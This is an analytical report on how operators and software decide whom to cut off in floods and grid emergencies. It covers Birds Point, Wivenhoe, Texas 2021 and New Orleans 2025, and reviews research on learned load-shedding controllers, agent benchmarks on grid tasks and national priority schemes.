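In 1928 Congress set aside 130,000 acres of Missouri farmland, the Birds Point-New Madrid Floodway, to take overflow from the Mississippi River. When the river threatens Cairo, Illinois, Army engineers can blow up the levee and flood the farmland. ProPublica's *How the Army Corps' Hesitation Nearly Destroyed a City* describes Cairo in 2011 as an impoverished, majority-Black city of 2,800. About 230 people lived in the floodway. The government had bought the right to flood the land decades earlier, but engineers had done so only once, in 1937.

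*Divine Providence* (Camillo, 2012) describes the plan in force in 2011, which dated from 1986. Camillo is the historian of the Mississippi River Commission, which controls the floodway, and he attended its meetings during the flood. When the gauge at Cairo reads 56 feet, barges carrying explosives leave Memphis. Crews start preparing the levee at 59 feet and finish by 60. The commission's president orders the breach before the river reaches 61 feet, if forecasters expect it to keep rising. The president may also act from 58 feet if the levees show signs of severe stress. Engineers had also built about nine miles of the levee lower than the rest, so that the river would begin spilling into the floodway at 60.5 feet without an order.

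People had argued for more than 80 years about whose land to flood. Landowners won an injunction in 1983, but an appeals court overturned it the next year, holding that the law left the decision to the agency. Missouri sued again in April 2011 and lost in three courts within days, ending with the US Supreme Court. Because the choice of land was already settled, Major General Michael Walsh, the commission's president, only had to decide whether and when to give the order.

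On April 28, with the gauge at 58.7 feet, Walsh's advisers disagreed. Major General John Peabody, who controlled reservoirs upstream, urged him to load the explosives as soon as possible. Colonel Vernie Reichling, who was preparing the floodway, thought the state of the levees did not yet justify using it. Walsh waited. That evening, river water forced its way under Cairo's floodwall and burst through the ground behind it, carrying soil. A crew worked all night to build a ten-foot bank around the hole.

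Two days later, Reichling recommended moving the barges to the levee, but Walsh moved them only part of the way. On the morning of May 1, Reichling asked to load the explosives, telling Walsh that the only question left was when to use them. Walsh sent the barges to the levee but did not let the crews load. According to ProPublica, he reversed that decision five hours later, and thunderstorms then delayed the crews for half a day. They set off the explosives at 10:03 p.m. on May 2, with the river at a record 61.72 feet. USGS's *New Madrid Floodway before and after breach* reports that the river near Cairo fell by nearly half a foot in the first hour.

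The plan had called for a breach before 61 feet. ProPublica cites experts who blame the delay for millions of dollars of avoidable damage around Cairo. A year later, the Army Corps of Engineers said the breach had saved billions, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Flood of 2011 anniversary* (2012). Both claims may be right, since one concerns the timing and the other the decision to use the floodway at all. The farmers suffered heavy losses either way. St. Louis Public Radio's *Will record flood of '11 lead to changes in Mississippi River management* (2011) reported that many of their acres were still under water nearly six weeks after the breach.

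A device that breached the levee at a set gauge reading would have spared Cairo the delay, but Peabody's staff were changing that reading. They had been holding the river down at Cairo by storing water behind dams in Kentucky and Tennessee, some of them under repair and subject to safety limits. The two largest reservoirs in this effort had used 21 percent of their flood storage on April 27, and 74 and 70 percent by May 1. The gauge rose slowly while upstream storage ran out, and a rule based only on the gauge would not have accounted for that loss of storage. The gauge also could not measure "severe stress" in the levees, which patrols had to look for on foot.

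The plan also treated loading the explosives as a preparation, but in practice loading them nearly committed Walsh to detonating them. James Lloyd, one of the plan's developers, warned Walsh that removing the explosives would take weeks or months, and that residents could not go home until crews had finished. Camillo thinks this advice influenced Walsh throughout the flood. The planners could have dealt with this problem in 1986. An explosive that crews could remove in a day would have let Walsh prepare early without committing himself.

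Still, it is not clear that waiting was a mistake. On April 27 forecasters lowered the expected peak from 61 feet to 60.5, and the rain was about to pause. On May 2 they forecast 63 feet. R.D. James, a member of the commission whose family owned land in the floodway, told Defense Media Network that this forecast made him realize a decision was imminent. If the river had peaked at 60.5 feet and the levees had held, an early breach would have ruined the farms needlessly.

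### The flood manual at Wivenhoe Dam

Wivenhoe Dam, upstream of Brisbane in Australia, stores the region's drinking water and also holds back floods. About half of the river's catchment lies below the dam, so its engineers can control only part of any flood. They worked from a manual that flood engineers had written for their own use, and it ranked the possible harms more fully than the Birds Point plan did. The safety of the dam came first, then keeping water out of urban areas, then sparing rural communities, whose bridges a high river covers. Keeping the reservoir full came fourth, and wildlife came last. The New South Wales Court of Appeal's *Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority t/as Seqwater v Rodriguez & Sons* (2021) describes four strategies based on this ranking:

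| Strategy | Predicted reservoir level | Main aim | Limit on the flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | Below 68.5 m | Keep rural bridges open | Releases of up to 1,900 m³ per second |
| W2 | 68.5 to 74 m | Shift from protecting bridges to protecting the city | 3,500 m³ per second at Lowood, below the dam |
| W3 | 68.5 to 74 m | Protect the city | 4,000 m³ per second at Moggill, just above the city |
| W4 | Above 74 m | Protect the dam | None fixed, but as little harm downstream as possible |

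Wivenhoe also has a spillway with three plugs that work like the low stretch of levee at Birds Point. If the reservoir rises past 75.7 meters, the first plug washes away, and nobody can stop the outflow until the level has dropped by almost nine meters.

In early January 2011, torrential rain fell on the catchment. On two days, water flowed into the reservoir at more than 10,000 cubic meters per second. The level rose until the engineers feared for the dam, and they released a large volume of water when the rivers downstream were already high. Large areas of Brisbane and neighboring Ipswich flooded. A sporting goods store, Rodriguez & Sons, led a class action on behalf of some 6,500 people. It argued that the engineers should have used the forecasts to start large releases days earlier, and that they had prioritized the bridges over the city for too long.

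The store won at first. In *Rodriguez & Sons Pty Ltd v Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority* (2019), a judge of the Supreme Court of New South Wales found Seqwater (the dam's owner), SunWater (another state-owned company) and the state of Queensland negligent, in a judgment of more than 1,500 pages. In 2021 the Court of Appeal threw out the case against Seqwater. By then, the other two had agreed to pay their share of almost $900 million in compensation (Neilson, 2021, *Seqwater decision to be reviewed for potential High Court appeal*).

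Much of the dispute was about how to predict the reservoir level. The manual required engineers to choose a strategy based on the level they expected, but it did not specify whether to allow for the water they would release in the meantime. The trial judge held that they had to assume no releases, but the Court of Appeal held that they did not have to.

The difference is large. For most of 8 and 9 January, the dam was releasing about 1,300 cubic meters per second. Over one day, that comes to:

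1,300 × 60 × 60 × 24 = 112,320,000 cubic meters

This is enough water to raise a reservoir standing at 68.5 meters by nearly a meter. Engineers with the same rain forecast could therefore choose W1, which favors the bridges, under one reading of the manual and W3, which favors the city, under the other. The trial judge also required them to use four-day forecasts, over which the gap would be about four times as large.

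Both courts held that the engineers had to take forecasts into account, and rejected Seqwater's argument that the manual required engineers to plan only for rain that had already fallen. But the engineers still had to judge how far to trust a forecast, and whether the rain would fall above the dam, where they could hold it back, or below.

Seqwater's victory does not show that its engineers chose well, because the Court of Appeal applied a lenient test that Queensland law provides for public authorities. Seqwater was liable only if its conduct was so unreasonable that no authority in its position could properly have considered it reasonable. The judges added that even a departure from the manual would not automatically fail this test.

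They also remarked that engineers should not have to debate what a manual means during a flood. Writing the manual as a program would have prevented this debate, because a program cannot calculate a future water level until someone specifies whether to count releases. The manual's writers would have had to decide this in 2009, when they last revised it. But a programmer might have decided it without noticing that it mattered, and the engineers might have followed the result without knowing the assumption behind it.

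### Fire weather in California

California's electric utilities use two kinds of rule to keep their lines from starting wildfires, and each leaves a different part of the choice to people. In a fire-weather power cut, meteorologists compare the forecast wind, humidity and dryness of the vegetation with thresholds for each area, and a manager decides whether to switch off the lines. The utility can usually warn customers a day or more ahead, which gives someone who relies on a breathing machine time to find a battery or leave. But the outage tends to be long, because crews have to inspect the lines for damage after the wind drops.

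Fast-trip settings make the protective devices on a line more sensitive on dangerous days. If a branch touches the wire, the device cuts the power in a fraction of a second, before the fault releases much energy. People decide in advance when and where to use these settings, and the device then cuts the power automatically when it detects a fault. Customers lose power only if something goes wrong on the line, but they get no warning, and a fault caused by a squirrel can black out a neighborhood as easily as one caused by a falling tree.

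A manager who cuts power based on a forecast causes certain harm to prevent a fire that might never have started. Inspectors may later find a broken branch on a dead line, which suggests that the cut prevented a fire, but most of the customers who lost power will never learn whether it was necessary. A fast-trip device cuts power only when it detects a fault, so it interrupts fewer people unnecessarily. However, a spark may start a fire before the device responds, and the device may not detect a weak fault at all. In a violent windstorm with many faults at once, the forecast cut is safer.

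Both rules identify dangerous lines better than they account for the harm of an outage. The same weather threshold can apply to a line that supplies a vacation home and one that supplies a town's water pumps. A utility can use separate thresholds, or install a switch that keeps the pumps running, but only if it knows beforehand what each line supplies.

### Texas, February 2021

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the state's own grid, which can import little power from its neighbors. In the early hours of 15 February 2021, during extreme cold, power stations there began failing faster than operators could replace the lost power. The fullest account is *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), by the federal energy regulator (FERC) and the body that sets reliability standards for North American grids (NERC).

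ERCOT's operators ordered local utilities to disconnect customers in ever larger blocks:

| Time (a.m.) | New cuts ordered (MW) | Total ordered (MW) | Grid frequency (Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:20 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 59.944 |
| 1:45 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 59.820 |
| 1:50 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 59.496 |
| 1:55 | 3,500 | 8,500 | 59.306 |
| 2:00 | 2,000 | 10,500 | Rising, and above 60 by 2:02 |

At 1:51 a.m. the frequency fell below 59.4 Hz, which started a nine-minute timer in the protection systems of many power stations. If the timer had run out, about 17,000 MW of generation would have disconnected, and the whole Texas grid might have gone dark. The operators got the frequency back above 59.4 Hz after 4 minutes and 23 seconds.

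Load-shedding relays did very little to help. The first stage was set to operate at 59.3 Hz, and the lowest frequency recorded that night was 59.304 Hz. A few relays close to their setting operated and removed 276 MW. Between 59.3 and 59.4 Hz, the power stations' timer was running but the relays were not set to operate, so only people could save the grid. Each setting may have seemed sensible on its own. FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations*, which gives the inquiry's preliminary findings, recommends coordinating them.

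Only a detailed simulation could show whether the relays would have done better than the operators. FERC and NERC note that the first stage would have cut another 5 percent of demand beyond what the operators had already ordered. The frequency might then have risen too high, or the voltage might have risen in places and tripped more power stations, as it did in Spain in 2025.

The cuts lasted nearly three days and reached 20,000 MW on the evening of 15 February. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died, most of them from causes connected to the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning. The death toll shows how much harm a power cut can do when it lasts for days instead of an hour. It doesn't show that ordering the cuts was wrong, because it doesn't separate deliberate cuts from outages caused by weather-damaged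 lines, and because the entire state might have lost power without the deliberate cuts.

Utilities had planned to rotate the cuts so that nobody went without power for long. But ERCOT's rules reserve feeders carrying at least 25 percent of demand for the automatic relays, and utilities also spare feeders with critical loads. If the feeders with critical loads carry another 30 percent, that leaves 45 percent for rotation. To keep 28 percent of demand disconnected, roughly the worst level in Texas, operators would have to disconnect each remaining feeder 62 percent of the time, or about 15 hours a day.

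Some operators therefore cut feeders that they had reserved for the relays. This spread the hardship a little, but it also left less load for the relays to disconnect in an emergency. If another large power station had failed, some of the relays would have shed no load because their breakers were already open.

### The gas plants missing from the lists

Texas utilities had lists of critical loads that included hospitals and police stations, but most of the natural gas facilities the inquiry surveyed were not on any list, although gas fueled many of the state's power stations. When utilities cut power to gas wells and processing plants, they reduced the fuel supply, which reduced the power supply and made further cuts more likely.

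A program that ranked feeders from the same list would have made the same mistake. In the earlier five-feeder example, the best way to shed 100 MW was to cut B, C and E, which removed 110 MW of demand. Suppose feeder E supplies a gas plant that fuels a 50 MW power station. Cutting E would shut the station down, so the same cut would relieve the grid by only 60 MW, and the operator would have to find another 40 MW. Cutting A and C instead would have met the target. The harm weight on feeder E would not reflect this unless someone had traced the gas from the plant to the power station.

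The missing entries made the crisis worse, but they did not cause it. FERC found that 60 percent of the gas-fired units with fuel problems had already suffered outages or reductions by 14 February, the day before the cuts began. Nobody knows exactly how much the cuts added to these problems, because ice and wind were knocking out power to gas facilities at the same time. Freezing equipment caused more of the generation failures than fuel problems did. The freezing was also foreseeable, since cold weather had endangered the grid three times in the previous ten years and regulators had repeatedly advised power companies to prepare.

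Some people corrected the lists during the emergency. FERC and NERC report that two utilities on the Southwest Power Pool's neighboring grid contacted gas companies and either spared their facilities or checked that they had generators on site. Farther east, operators at MISO also used discretion. At 4:17 a.m. on 15 February, they could have relieved MISO's overloaded lines by curtailing power flowing through its network to the Southwest Power Pool. They knew that both neighbors were in trouble, so they arranged for another operator to turn down some wind farms instead and put off the curtailment for about three hours. A fixed rule that looked only at the overloaded lines would have curtailed the power at once.

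Some failures came from bad lists, but a deep enough shortage can force power cuts even to customers on a good one. The city of Denton lost its gas supply and had to cut power to nursing homes and water pumping stations, the kind of customers these lists are meant to protect.

After the disaster, FERC recommended new standards that would require grid operators to identify critical gas facilities and protect them from manual cuts. It also wanted utilities to keep the feeders they cut by hand separate from those they reserve for relays. If utilities had to cut reserved feeders by hand, FERC said they should start with those the relays would cut last, to leave the early relay stages intact. Texas has since required its regulators to designate critical gas facilities.

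A 2025 Texas law also requires very large new customers, including data centers, to be able to reduce their demand or disconnect in a grid emergency, so utilities might cut them first. *Data Center Load Reductions* (Albustami, Taha and colleagues, 2026) reports that large customers seeking connection in Texas in March 2026 wanted about 410 GW in total, roughly 87 percent of it for data centers. That is nearly six times the record winter demand that ERCOT met in February 2021, though many of these projects may never be built.

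Cutting off a data center first is appealing because one switch can remove as much demand as a small city without leaving any home cold, and many data centers have batteries and generators. But the harm may only be less visible if a hospital or an emergency call center depends on the computers inside. A data center can also disconnect from the grid before anyone orders it to. In July 2024, a transmission line fault in the eastern United States led data centers to shed about 1,500 MW within seconds.

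An operator cannot disconnect load that has already left the grid. Albustami and colleagues show that an operator may be unable to tell from electrical measurements at a data center's grid connection whether its equipment has switched to backup power or its computers are doing less work. An operator who counts on 1,000 MW from data centers needs to know which, because the computers may resume work at any moment. In July 2026, FERC told NERC to submit reliability standards for such customers by the end of the year.

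### Who, when and what else

| Case | Settled beforehand | Open until the emergency | Could have been settled earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds Point | Whose land to flood, and the gauge readings for each step | How high the river would rise, and whether the levees would hold | How to load explosives without committing to use them |
| Wivenhoe | The order of priorities, and the flows that would damage the city | How much rain would fall, and where | Whether a predicted level allows for releases |
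| California | Weather thresholds, and where to use fast-trip settings | Whether a forecast justifies a cut | What each line supplies, and who needs backup power |
| Texas | Relay settings, and protection for hospitals | How many power stations would fail, and for how long | Which gas facilities to protect, and which feeders to keep for the relays |

In both floods, people had decided whom to sacrifice long before the water rose. Those decisions were painful, and the landowners at Birds Point never accepted the one that affected them, but neither Walsh nor the engineers at Wivenhoe had to make them under pressure. Planners could not settle in advance when to act, because that depended on rain that had not yet fallen. A rule cannot make a forecast right, but it can set how certain the forecast must be before somebody acts on it, which would at least have given Walsh a standard to apply.

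Texas had the opposite problem. Operators could tell from the falling frequency when to cut power, almost to the minute, but their lists were a poor guide to which customers to cut off. This failure was more avoidable, since the gas plants and the power stations they supplied had been there for years. A utility that wants to automate such a choice would do well to start with the list, and to ask every power station on its grid where its fuel comes from.

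## Does software choose better than operators in the minutes available?

When Entergy, the utility that serves New Orleans, had to cut off customers on 25 May 2025, it already had a list of critical customers and a program for applying it, but its operators could not use the program. They spent six minutes cutting feeders by hand, then switched to breakers that disconnect whole areas at once. They had about half an hour in all, which was enough time for software to help but not for much discussion.

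### New Orleans, 25 May 2025

The wider region had enough electricity that afternoon, but too few lines to bring it into southeast Louisiana. A tornado in March had knocked out one of the four major lines into the area. According to MISO's *May 25 Transmission Load Shed Event* (2025), a presentation to the state's utility regulator, 12 generating units with a combined capacity of about 6,500 MW were also offline, eight of them unexpectedly. MISO runs the grid across much of the central United States, and Entergy has to follow its emergency orders.

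Entergy's *May 2025 Load Shed After Action Report* (2025) gives the fullest timeline. Entergy's engineers had anticipated trouble, and on 22 May they proposed switching some lines to send power around the bottleneck. MISO agreed, and at 12:56 p.m. on 25 May it was still telling Entergy that the plan "relieves the constraint entirely".

Around 4 p.m., MISO found that if one more large line failed, another would be so overloaded that outages might cascade across the region. It declared an emergency and asked Entergy to study the switching plan again. At 4:20 it ordered Entergy to "shed 500 MWs of load in the Slidell and New Orleans areas". MISO did not specify which substations, and Entergy's model still showed that switching lines would be enough. When Entergy's operators called back at 4:25 to ask about the switching plan, they learned that MISO no longer expected it to work, apparently because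 MISO's model predicted voltage problems.

The first cuts came at 4:33. Staff at Entergy's distribution center, who control the feeders, could not cut load in Slidell because another utility, Cleco, controls it. Their load-shedding program normally cuts the least critical feeders first and rotates the outages, but it covered less than 500 MW of load, so they picked feeders by hand, sparing priority customers. By 4:39 they had shed 75 MW.

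That was too slow for Entergy's transmission operators in Jackson, Mississippi, who told the distribution staff to stop and began opening breakers on the high-voltage network. They chose breakers that would relieve the threatened line most, checked how many megawatts each would remove, and avoided any that would make matters worse elsewhere. Entergy does not list the importance of the customers among the operators' criteria. At 4:53, 33 minutes after the order, MISO told them the overload had fallen below its emergency threshold. The usual limit is 30 minutes.

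Entergy shed 458 MW in total. Axios' *Entergy, grid operator promise earlier warnings after Memorial Day weekend outages* reports that about 100,000 customers lost power on a hot holiday weekend without public warning. The last of Entergy's customers got power back at 10:41 p.m.

### What better software would have changed

Better software would have helped most with speed. The distribution staff shed 75 MW in six minutes. At that rate, shedding 458 MW would have taken almost 37 minutes, until about 5:10 p.m. A program that covered every feeder in the area and could open many breakers at once would probably have needed only a minute or two, and could still have spared priority customers.

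The program would also have needed to account for location, because in a local overload a megawatt shed in one place may relieve the line much more than a megawatt shed in another. Engineers call the relief per megawatt shed a load shift factor. Suppose the line needs 50 MW of relief. The operator has to shed 200 MW at a substation with a factor of 0.25, but 500 MW at one with a factor of 0.1. The feeder-selection formula would have to multiply the power on each feeder by this factor. Sparing a clinic near the bottleneck could then mean cutting off two and a half times as much load farther away. Entergy wants MISO to send these factors, with a list of substations, whenever MISO orders such a cut.

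Entergy blames the vague order for much of the trouble. Its staff practice load shedding twice a year, and it had redesigned its procedures after the February 2021 storm that blacked out much of Texas. But the procedures were organized by area, and the order didn't make clear which of them to activate. The transmission operators believed they had to pass the order on word for word, and they weren't sure how far they could question it. A faster ranking program would not have resolved either problem. An electronic form that MISO could not send without naming substations might have, though MISO staff would still have had to choose them.

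The conflict between the two models is harder to fix. A more powerful optimizer at Entergy would still have used Entergy's model, so it would have recommended switching lines without disconnecting any customers. That model simplified neighboring networks, including Cleco equipment that was heavily loaded that day. MISO's model covered them in full, which is a good reason to trust it more.

MISO's model relies on assumptions too. Entergy questions the 120 percent overload threshold in MISO's cascade studies, because reliability standards require protective relays to tolerate loads of up to 150 percent. A lower threshold would make a cascade more likely in the simulation than on the real grid. Entergy also reports that MISO's study never reached a solution, which can mean that the voltage would collapse or just that the calculation failed. MISO told the regulator only that cascading outages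 "may have resulted" without the cuts.

Both companies had reason to defend their own decisions, and their accounts do not settle whether the cuts were necessary. Entergy did switch the lines at 6:18 p.m., and says this helped it restore power and avoid cuts the next day. But much of the load was already off by then, so the switch doesn't prove that the plan would have worked at 4:20.

Software might have done more good earlier in the day. The two companies had discussed the switching plan informally since 22 May. A program that retested the plan in MISO's model every few minutes would have shown when it stopped working, perhaps early enough to warn the public. More notice would also have let Entergy call on customers whose contracts allow it to interrupt their supply. Entergy Louisiana's *May 25 Load Shed Event* (2025), the utility's presentation to the regulator, says there was no time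 to do that first. People who had never agreed to an interruption therefore lost power before Entergy could call on those customers. Davante Lewis, a state utility commissioner, complained that utilities favor industrial customers over homes and small businesses, according to Axios.

### Programs that learn to shed load

The operators in Jackson relied on their experience of the local grid, but few people have much experience of an emergency like this one. Entergy had been through only one other, in 2014, since joining MISO. Because real cases are scarce, researchers train programs on simulated ones. Many use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions in thousands of simulated emergencies and receives a score for each result. The score typically rewards a stable grid and penalizes lost load, and the program gradually comes to favor actions that score well.

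In the largest test, *Towards Intelligent Emergency Control for Large-scale Power Systems* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) ran 56,000 scenarios on an invented network of more than 3,000 nodes that resembles the Texas grid. Its program shed 26 percent less load on average than existing rule-based control, and did better in 99.7 percent of the scenarios. In New Orleans, a 26 percent reduction would have been about 120 MW, though the operators there may have faced a different kind of problem. The rules did at least as well in the other 170 or so scenarios, and the average gives little indication of how badly the program did in those.

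Other designs put a controller at each place where load can be shed, so it doesn't have to wait for instructions from a distant computer. *Machine Learning for Scalable and Optimal Load Shedding Under Power System Contingency* (Zhou and Zhu, 2024) trains a neural network for each load center in advance. In an emergency, the network can use local measurements to compute that center's part of the best solution for the whole grid. *Real-Time Adaptive Load Shedding Using Dual DDQN* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) pairs two learned programs at each load station, one that sets how much load to cut and another that sets how long to wait before cutting.

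Two other designs address weaknesses that real blackouts have exposed. *Multi-objective deep reinforcement learning for frequency emergency control* (2026) scores the program on voltage as well as frequency, which matters because the Iberian relays responded to frequency alone. *Real time resilient power system operation* (2026) tests its controller with up to three components out of service at once, whereas the standard N-1 test removes only one.

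| Program | Simulated network | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | More than 3,000 nodes | 26 percent less load shed than under rule-based control |
| Zhou and Zhu | 118 and 2,000 nodes | Much less computing and communication during the emergency |
| Yang and colleagues | 39 nodes | Frequency recovered within the limits that grid codes set |
| *Multi-objective deep reinforcement learning for frequency emergency control* | 39 nodes | Frequency stayed above 59.58 Hz, with much less load shed than under an earlier learned controller |
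| *Real time resilient power system operation* | 30 and 118 nodes | Less load shed and fewer limits broken than under conventional and other learned methods |

All of these results come from simulation. Any reported comparison is with a fixed rule, a conventional program or another learned program, never with a person. Several of the programs also work on a different timescale from an operator. The frequency controller in the 39-node test settles the grid within 40 seconds, so it is better compared with a load-shedding relay. These experiments make it plausible that software could have found a smaller cut than the operators in Jackson did, but none of them tested that.

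### Outside the training conditions

A program trained on simulated emergencies may do badly in one the simulations left out. *Reinforcement Learning for Power-Flow Network Analysis* (2026) lists rare but critical failures among the main obstacles to using reinforcement learning on real grids, along with safety limits and the large amount of training such programs need.

The 39-node frequency controller handled faults in places it had not seen in training, demand between 90 and 110 percent of the usual level, and communication delays of up to 0.8 seconds. These tests are useful, but operators are most likely to need the controller in extreme weather, which can push demand well outside the tested range.

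Even a small loss of accuracy can matter. *Knowledge-data fusion framework for frequency security assessment in low-inertia power systems* (2025) examines programs that judge whether a grid's frequency will stay within safe limits. One trained only on data fell from 97 percent accuracy to 94 percent in conditions it had not been trained on, which doubled its error rate. A version that combined data with the physics of the grid performed better in those conditions.

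*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) found a much larger drop on a simulated 14-node grid. A learned program that switches lines kept the grid running for an average of 164 out of 200 time steps in normal conditions, but only 50 after a line failed. Malik then added a "shield", which simulates each proposed action and blocks it if a line would overload. With the shield, the average after a line failure rose to 158 steps. On a larger grid, however, the unshielded program lasted all 200 steps, so the evidence is mixed.

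A shield is still a sensible precaution, but it can only be as good as the model it uses. In New Orleans, a shield based on Entergy's model would have approved the switching plan that MISO's model rejected.

### Shedding load during an attack

An attacker can create conditions that no prewritten list of feeders to cut was designed for. In an instability attack, an intruder uses a measurement from one part of the grid to alter equipment in another, creating a feedback loop that amplifies small swings. Such attacks are not common today. Tackett, Francis and colleagues (2025) simulated them on a 14-node network in *Machine-Learning Driven Load Shedding to Mitigate Instability Attacks in Power Grids*. In two simulations that started with the grid in the same condition, the operator made the same cut, which stopped one attack but made the other worse.

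Their program takes ten seconds of measurements from the whole network and predicts, for each load, whether cutting it would steady the grid. Only 23 percent of the cuts in the test cases would have done so. The program was right 92 percent of the time, but one that always answered no would have been right 77 percent of the time.

The more useful figure is that 95 percent of the cuts the program labeled safe were safe. Tackett and colleagues achieved this by setting the program to be cautious, which also made it miss about a third of the cuts that would have worked. An operator who followed its advice during an attack would still choose a useless or harmful cut about one time in 20. But because the program labels every load, the operator could choose a safe cut that spares a hospital.

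These figures may overstate the program's performance, because its test cases came from the same set of simulations as its training cases. For many of the attacks, no single cut worked. The researchers did not test what happens when an intruder falsifies the measurements, which someone already inside the network might well try. They also note that control rooms usually collect data too slowly to respond to such an attack, so a utility would need faster monitoring first.

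### Language-model agents on grid tasks

Each of the programs so far learns one narrow task. An agent built on a language model can also read instructions, write code and call other software. In principle, such an agent could have noticed that MISO's order covered an area Entergy did not control, and drafted a question about it.

*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) tested agents in June 2026 on 41 kinds of engineering task, including switching lines and shedding load, restoring service after a fault, and choosing relay settings. A separate program recalculates the physics of each answer. An answer that breaks a hard limit scores 0, however well the agent explains it, and the best possible answer scores 1. Trashchenkov also gave three agents newly generated versions of the tasks to check that they had not memorized the published ones.

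| Model | Agent software | Score on published tasks | Score on fresh tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 0.973 | 0.995 |
| Composer 2.5 | Cursor | 0.973 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | OpenCode | 0.951 | 0.973 |
| Kimi K2.5 | OpenCode | 0.93 | Not tested |
| GLM-4.6 | OpenCode | 0.78 | Not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | OpenCode | 0.71 | Not tested |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | OpenCode | 0.66 | Not tested |

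The best agents have nearly solved these tasks. All three leading agents located one fault correctly but were marked wrong, which exposed an error in the checking program's model of the grid.

Results depend on the surrounding software as well as the model. When Trashchenkov ran the last four models in Aider, a code-editing tool, they scored between 0.44 and 0.85, and GLM-4.6 dropped from 0.78 to 0.44. Some of the errors would be dangerous in a control room, such as an answer that understated a fault current by a factor of a thousand. A utility may have to use weaker models because cost, security rules or the need to work offline can rule out the strongest ones.

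A high score on this benchmark falls far short of showing that an agent could handle an emergency like the one in New Orleans. The test networks have only a few nodes, the agents don't have to operate professional grid software, and Trashchenkov ran each configuration only once. He describes the use of such agents on power systems as almost entirely experimental.

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test closer to an operator's work. The agent has to inspect a grid, run simulations, look for dangerous failures and suggest remedies, with a limited budget for checking its own results. The scoring penalizes "false-safe" verdicts, in which the agent declares an insecure grid secure. If MISO was right, Entergy's model produced a false-safe result on 25 May.

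### Many operators with the same advantage

Most of these experiments give one program control of a grid. A real grid has many companies, and software that helps one may not help them all. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) explore this in a RAND working paper, *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*. In their model, some operators generate power and others buy it for consumers. Each tries to maximize its own payoff, and everyone loses if supply and demand do not match.

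In each round, one operator may change how much it generates or consumes. It picks an option at random, but better options are more likely:

probability of option a = exp(T × u(a)) / sum of exp(T × u(b)) over every option b

Here u is the payoff from an option, and T sets how strongly the operator favors high payoffs. If there are only two options and T × u is 5 lower for the bad one, the operator will choose the bad one in about 0.7 percent of rounds.

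In the version that caused trouble, AI-equipped operators could choose any option, while the rest could consider only options close to their current one. Ordinary operators therefore made small mistakes that the next operator could usually correct, but an AI-equipped operator could make a much larger mistake that the others could not always offset. With only a few AI-equipped operators, total welfare rose toward its best level and stayed there. As their number grew, more simulations ended in a much worse state that was also stable.

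Tapia and colleagues also gave AI-equipped operators faster decisions, more reliable communications or a better chance of picking the best option, and none of these caused the slide. The danger in the model comes from how large a step operators can take and has little to do with how well they choose. Restricting everyone to small steps prevented the slide, but welfare settled at about −970,000, compared with about −15,000 in the best cases and −4.5 million in the bad state.

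This is weak evidence about real control rooms. The RAND team built their model on an earlier one whose results they could not fully reproduce. In the game, lines cannot overload, outages cannot cascade, and "AI" means little more than a longer list of options. Tapia and colleagues present the findings as a reason for more research.

Still, Tackett and colleagues raise a similar worry about load shedding itself. If many local controllers each cut load at the same moment, they could destabilize the grid. Any design that puts a separate controller at each load center carries this risk unless its designers train and test the controllers together. Yang and colleagues train theirs together.

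A utility could also limit how much load any one program may cut at a time, as the stages of a relay scheme already do. But too low a limit would bring back the problem Entergy had at 4:39 p.m., when its staff were sparing the right customers and shedding load too slowly.

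## Can a machine be given the right priorities?

The learned programs that beat fixed rules in simulation did so mainly by shedding fewer megawatts, regardless of who lost power. Any program that ranks who should bear losses includes a judgment about whose losses matter more, even if nobody wrote it down, so it matters where the ranking comes from and who approved it.

### Who writes the list now

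Australia publishes its arrangement, which splits the decision among several bodies. *Load Shedding*, a fact sheet from AEMO, the company that operates the country's main grids, explains that AEMO decides how much demand to cut and for how long, but not which areas lose power. In each state, an office called the Jurisdictional System Security Coordinator sets the order of the cuts, with advice from the government and the network companies. In Victoria, AEMO itself holds that office.

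AEMO's *Manual Load Shedding Standard* (2019) describes the schedules the coordinator has to produce. One lists sensitive loads, any ranking among them, and any that AEMO may not cut without the coordinator's approval. Another ranks the remaining loads. Transmission companies turn these schedules into detailed plans and review them every year with the local distribution companies.

The standard also includes a priority unrelated to harm. Where the schedules leave a choice, companies should start with the blocks of customers they can disconnect using the fewest remote commands and phone calls. This makes sense when time is short, as Entergy's slow start in New Orleans showed, but it means some people lose power first because their circuit is easy to switch off.

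Britain sorts customers into classes. The UK Government's *Electricity Supply Emergency Code (ESEC)* (2026) sets out who keeps power when a long shortage forces planned cuts:

| Tier | Who can qualify | Who supports the application |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power stations, gas terminals and other sites the energy system needs | The system operator advises on additions |
| 1 | Sites where a power failure would soon endanger lives, such as hospitals with emergency departments and intensive care | A government department |
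| 2 | Emergency control rooms, water works, large care homes, prisons, major airports, vital data centers | A government department |
| 3 | Energy-intensive factories where repeated cuts would do damage worth at least 10 percent of the site's fixed assets, or that would need over 12 hours to restart | An independent financial assessor |

Most applicants must also show that they cannot rely on a standby generator and that protecting them would not keep too many of their neighbors connected. A small clinic or a patient on a breathing machine at home would probably not qualify, but a glassworks might. Ministers could defend this ranking of victims on the grounds that a portable battery can run a breathing machine but not a furnace.

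The code divides everyone else into 18 blocks, each with about 5 percent of demand, and cuts power to each in turn for three hours. Each block loses power for three hours in every 54 if one is off at a time, and for half the time if nine have to be off at once. In the plan for short emergencies, cuts in the next emergency start with the block after the last one cut. Much of rotation's appeal is that the government doesn't have to rank ordinary districts. But the code does not cover sudden shortages, and even its short-notice version needs at least eight hours' warning.

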